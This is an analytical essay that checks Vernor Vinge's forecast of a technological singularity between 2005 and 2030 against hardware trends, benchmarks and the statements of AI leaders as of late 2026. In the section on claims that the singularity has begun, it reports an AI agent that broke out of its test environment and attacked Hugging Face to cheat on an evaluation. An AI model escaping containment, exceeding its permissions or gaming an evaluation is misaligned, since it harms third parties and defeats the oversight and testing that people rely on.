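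Smarter-than-human minds would lead to still greater ones only under further conditions. A superintelligence that can outdo the world's AI researchers should be able to improve on their best work at least once, if there is room for improvement. A long series of improvements also requires a method that people or machines can keep extending, and gains that outpace the growing difficulty of each step. The improvements will come quickly only if delays in chips, energy and experiments don't hold them back. AlphaEvolve makes the first few improvements easy to believe in, but it is not evidence about whether they would continue for dozens of steps.

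The end of the human era is the consequence that follows least from the definition of superintelligence. A mind that outperforms people in virtually every domain would presumably also be better at politics and war, so the broadest definitions come close to implying that it could take control. They don't imply that it would want to or would have the opportunity. Vinge's forecast therefore needs further claims about what the machines will want, how far ahead of their rivals they will be, and how much people will hand over to them, and these are partly matters of choice.

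## Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A forecast that is always thirty years away can never be proved wrong, so Vinge gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

The forecast covers only the creation of a greater-than-human mind, not the faster progress or loss of control that Vinge thought would follow. He was right that nobody would create such a mind before 2005, under any definition he would have accepted. His prediction that it would happen by 2030 can't fail until the end of that year, which is four years away as of December 2026.

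Vinge never attached a probability to "surprised". He plainly meant that he expected a singularity by 2030, although his sentence, taken literally, also allows for one never happening. His "thirty years" ran out in March 2023, when no system came close to the stricter definitions of superintelligence, so he has missed the date he thought likely but not yet the one that would surprise him. In a 2003 note, printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still called the range reasonable, and when friends asked in 2010 whether the singularity was on schedule, he said it was.

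Vinge's dates came largely from the hardware trend. He described a workshop in August 1992 where researchers debated how far computers were from the raw power of a brain. Most of them accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years, which gives 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, while another thought they might fall short by a factor of 10 billion. If computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give, the smaller gap closes in 17 years and the larger in 57, so hardware would catch up in 2009 or 2049. The largest machines have grown faster than this because their budgets grew too, but Vinge's dates clearly depended on a guess about the brain's computing power as well as on the hardware trend.

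### Vinge's bets in 1998

On 15 September 1998, during the email discussion of his idea, Vinge ranked the possibilities from most to least probable, while remarking that it was "really foolish" to bet:

1. A very hard takeoff through vast numbers of small linked processors.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as a single superorganism.

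He left the next place in his ranking blank. The ranking doesn't name artificial intelligence built in a laboratory, though he mentioned it in the same message as a possible route. Yet by 2026 it had advanced further than any of the others, and it runs in huge data centres rather than in chips scattered through everyday objects. If a laboratory creates a greater mind by 2030, Vinge will have been right about the date but wrong about the most likely route. That would weaken his forecast somewhat, but it would also support his argument that the singularity has many possible routes and doesn't depend on the most likely one.

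Five years after the NASA paper, Vinge thought the route he had called easiest was more likely to fail than to succeed.

### Signs that a singularity is coming

One symptom Vinge said people could look for before 2030 was automation replacing "higher and higher level jobs". His 1993 examples were existing programs for algebra and engineering drawings, which took over drudgery. The 2026 examples from Genewein and colleagues are closer to the work of senior specialists. An AI system found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and teams of AI programs have competed to propose new uses for existing drugs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in December that two or three founders with a huge fleet of AI agents could now run businesses on a scale that was impossible a year earlier (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman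 says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Newsweek).

In 1998 Vinge set a harder test, "true, persistent technological unemployment", and excluded cases where jobs move to new sectors. The test isn't met if a machine takes over a programmer's task and the programmer finds other paid work. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, expected the outcome Vinge excluded, in which whole classes of jobs disappear but people find new ones, as they did after the industrial revolution. Vinge also expected a related symptom, that the best research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. The tiny companies Altman describes may be an early sign of this, but he has a commercial interest because he sells the agents they use.

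Another sign was that ideas would spread ever faster. When Vinge began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 he thought it took about eighteen months. He admitted he might be losing his imagination with age. His own idea is a poor example, since it took 43 years to go from *Omni* to the closing line of a Google conference. Cryptography is a better one. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government in late November and early December that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption. Eight technology companies then brought forward their deadline for adopting new encryption to the first half of 2027. That is very quick for large organisations, but they were responding to a security threat, and people have always acted faster on those than on radical ideas.

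Vinge's best sign of a coming singularity was how people build large systems. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet on failure if they kept using deterministic software engineering. If they turned to nondeterministic methods borrowed from biology, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that in "ten or fifteen years" (2008 to 2013) the most powerful systems might best be described in animal or biological terms. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every conventional program in a contest to recognise objects in photographs, and similar networks have dominated AI since.

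Engineers choose such a network's layout and a measure of success. A training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well, so the engineers don't write the rules it follows. In his April 2005 talk, Vinge foresaw programming as teaching, evolution, embryology and even sociology. Teaching is a fair description of how developers train language models, and AlphaEvolve uses evolution. Vinge also described "Mongo Projects", which people badly want and can't specify but feel sure they will recognise when they succeed. Building an assistant that can talk about anything is such a project.

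Vinge also predicted that software grown this way would be far more wasteful than the work of the most extravagant programmers of 2005, and that the waste would be hard to locate. If better methods cut the computing needed for training to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a network from ten years ago took about 59,000 times as much computing to train as an equally capable one would need now, and its designers couldn't have identified the excess.

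This sign has come about more fully than the others. People have found a way beyond software engineering, which removes the main reason for Vinge's second-ranked scenario but doesn't show how far the new approach can go.

### Signs that it will not come

Vinge also gave reasons the singularity might not happen. Hardware progress could level off, which in 1993 he placed in the early 2000s, or software could fail to make use of better hardware. He called the software limit Murphy's Counterpoint: the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. In 2007 he expected ambitious software projects to fail so badly that their owners would have to abandon them, after which buyers would lose interest in faster machines.

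Hardware didn't level off. If computing per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.5 a year since 1993, a dollar now buys about 650,000 times as much computing as it did then. Buyers haven't lost interest either, since spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for a decade. Vinge also pictured a future with very large databases and no software that could use them properly, whereas language models got most of their knowledge from very large collections of text.

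Project failures are harder to interpret, because Vinge granted in 1998 that some painful ones would happen even on the way to a singularity. The flaws in Linux are also hard to interpret, because they show both that people can't keep a program that size free of faults and that machines can now help them do it.

The Counterpoint could still be true. Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that each equal step in ability requires multiplying computing power, which is almost the same idea. Suppose that every tenfold increase in hardware raises the ceiling on software by one unit, and that a greater-than-human mind needs a ceiling four units above today's. Each year, hardware grows by a factor of about 3.75, counting both cheaper chips and bigger budgets, which raises the ceiling by 0.57 units. The ceiling would be high enough in seven years, late in 2033, or by the middle of 2030 if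 only two more units were needed. Nobody knows the real number, or how to measure the units, but the example shows that a logarithmic law would delay a singularity without preventing it, unless hardware stopped growing first.

Spending can't go on multiplying at this rate for long, and Genewein and colleagues think AI could reach the natural limits of its present methods by the end of the decade. They think it equally possible that no serious obstacle arises before then, in which case the effective computing power available would grow about a thousandfold. They expect to know which has happened by about 2030, when the period Vinge forecast ends.

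### The record of late 2026

In December 2026, AI is far ahead of people at some kinds of thinking and behind them at others, so it is hard to give a simple answer about whether it is smarter than humans.

Mathematics is its strongest field. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score had been about 5 per cent when the tier appeared in July 2025. People already knew the answers to those problems, so the proofs of open conjectures are better evidence of superhuman ability. Genewein and colleagues also mention a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a mathematical singularity, meaning that it breaks down after a finite time, when an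 outside force acts on the fluid. According to Sanders, the weaknesses in encryption also lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there, in systems that cryptographers had every reason to study closely.

Machines and people are about equally good at forecasting. The website Metaculus compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI programs. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. A year before the spring 2026 round, their lead had been 20 points. Forecasting draws on politics, economics and common sense, so this result is broader evidence than another theorem would be.

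Machines do worst at judging research. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human experts. Random guessing would match the model's score about one time in 25. In Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

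This is one small test in a young field, and even the experts often disagree. But it bears directly on Vinge's argument, in which greater minds take over invention, because inventors have to choose what to work on. A program like Lean can check a machine's proof immediately, whereas the value of a research proposal becomes clear only after somebody has worked on it for months. Machines therefore have much less to learn from when it comes to choosing research.

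### What each definition makes of it

Vinge probably didn't count a single superhuman skill as greater-than-human intelligence, because by that standard it would have arrived before 2005, too early for his forecast. Calculators had outdone everyone at arithmetic long before he gave his talk, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. If the standard were superhuman ability in a whole discipline, one could argue that AI met it in mathematics in 2026, at least for proving statements that people had already thought of.

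Present systems don't meet Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, a mind much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The word "practically" could allow for one odd weakness, such as poor taste in research proposals. But present systems also only match the best human forecasters, and the definition requires a mind to be much smarter than the best people.

AI is further from meeting the DeepMind standard, with its tens of thousands of experts. It has come nearest in mathematics, where an entire research field had failed for more than four decades to prove VP ≠ VNP. But the standard covers virtually every domain, and Genewein and colleagues don't count current models even as AGI.

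In 1998 Vinge claimed that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for a few more years. That is much easier to believe now than it was then, although 28 years is more than "a few". He also claimed that progress would become qualitatively harder to understand. This hasn't happened so far, since mathematicians have followed the machines' proofs and simplified some of them. But that doesn't show the claim is false, because it concerns minds that don't exist yet.

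| Standard | Verdict in December 2026 | Vinge's window |
|---|---|---|
| Better than everyone at one game | Met in 1997 | Too early |
| Better than everyone at proving stated theorems | Arguably met in 2026 | Inside |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Not met | Still open |
| Genewein and colleagues | Not met | Still open |
| Vinge's two claims | First more plausible, second untested | No date to miss |

The choice of definition could decide whether Vinge was right. Suppose that in 2029 a machine clearly surpasses the best person in nearly every field, but no machine outperforms whole research communities until 2033. His forecast would be right by Bostrom's definition but wrong by DeepMind's.

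Even a fixed definition may not give a single date. In his 2003 notes, Vinge allowed for a soft takeoff lasting decades, perhaps more than a century. A transition that long wouldn't fit inside a 25-year window, and people would have to agree on whether "occurs" refers to its beginning or its end.

### Claims that it has begun

Altman's 2025 essay opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the next sentence he writes that humanity is "close to" building superintelligence, so he didn't think anyone had built it yet. He describes the singularity as a process that "happens bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine. This description retains little of Vinge's second claim. Altman expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, and thought that living through the change would feel manageable.

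Altman also wrote that progress follows "one smooth curve", which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That is true of exponential growth. If something doubles every two years, its curve looks the same from 1995 as from 2025 once you rescale the axis. No point on such a curve stands out as the start, so Altman's description gives no reason to date the takeoff to 2025 rather than 1995.

Altman's later statements vary. In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk made the same claim within days. An agent running on two OpenAI models had just broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that a singularity would require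 AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI could shut it down. Jackson's test requires independence, which Vinge's definition doesn't mention, and a mind could surpass every human intellectually while doing only what it was told. But he was right that the attack wasn't evidence of a singularity, since breaking into computers is a narrow skill.

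By 6 December Altman had put humanity "on the eve of the singularity". He had placed it in the past in 2025, in the present in July and in the future in December. The models had only got better in that time, but the meaning of the word had changed. The December version is the closest to Vinge's, because Altman worried about machines much smarter than people and wanted governments to limit them so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". In the fuller account by 凤凰网, he added that history was no longer a reliable guide. Vinge would have recognised this worry, but he believed that laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first.

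Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, ended Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that he interprets the word to mean the era we are in. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he predicted AGI in four years or sooner. That is about when Vinge's window closes, but AGI is a lower bar than a mind greater than ours. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported his view that people will recognise the foothills only in ten years. Historians can reasonably identify an era afterwards, but nobody can use such an era to check a forecast in the meantime.

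Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity most loosely, as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. AlphaEvolve would have met that definition in 2025 by cutting the time needed to train Gemini by 1 per cent, even though no greater-than-human mind existed.

Others expect a longer wait, but for a different event. In a November debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation, meaning an even chance that it comes before or after that year. Full automation includes plumbing, nursing and building work, so it could easily come ten years after a machine that out-thinks every scientist. Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before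 2029. Such an AI would be the event Vinge forecast, so Erdil's estimates imply at least a 20 per cent chance that it will happen by 2030, even with a median for full automation ten years later.
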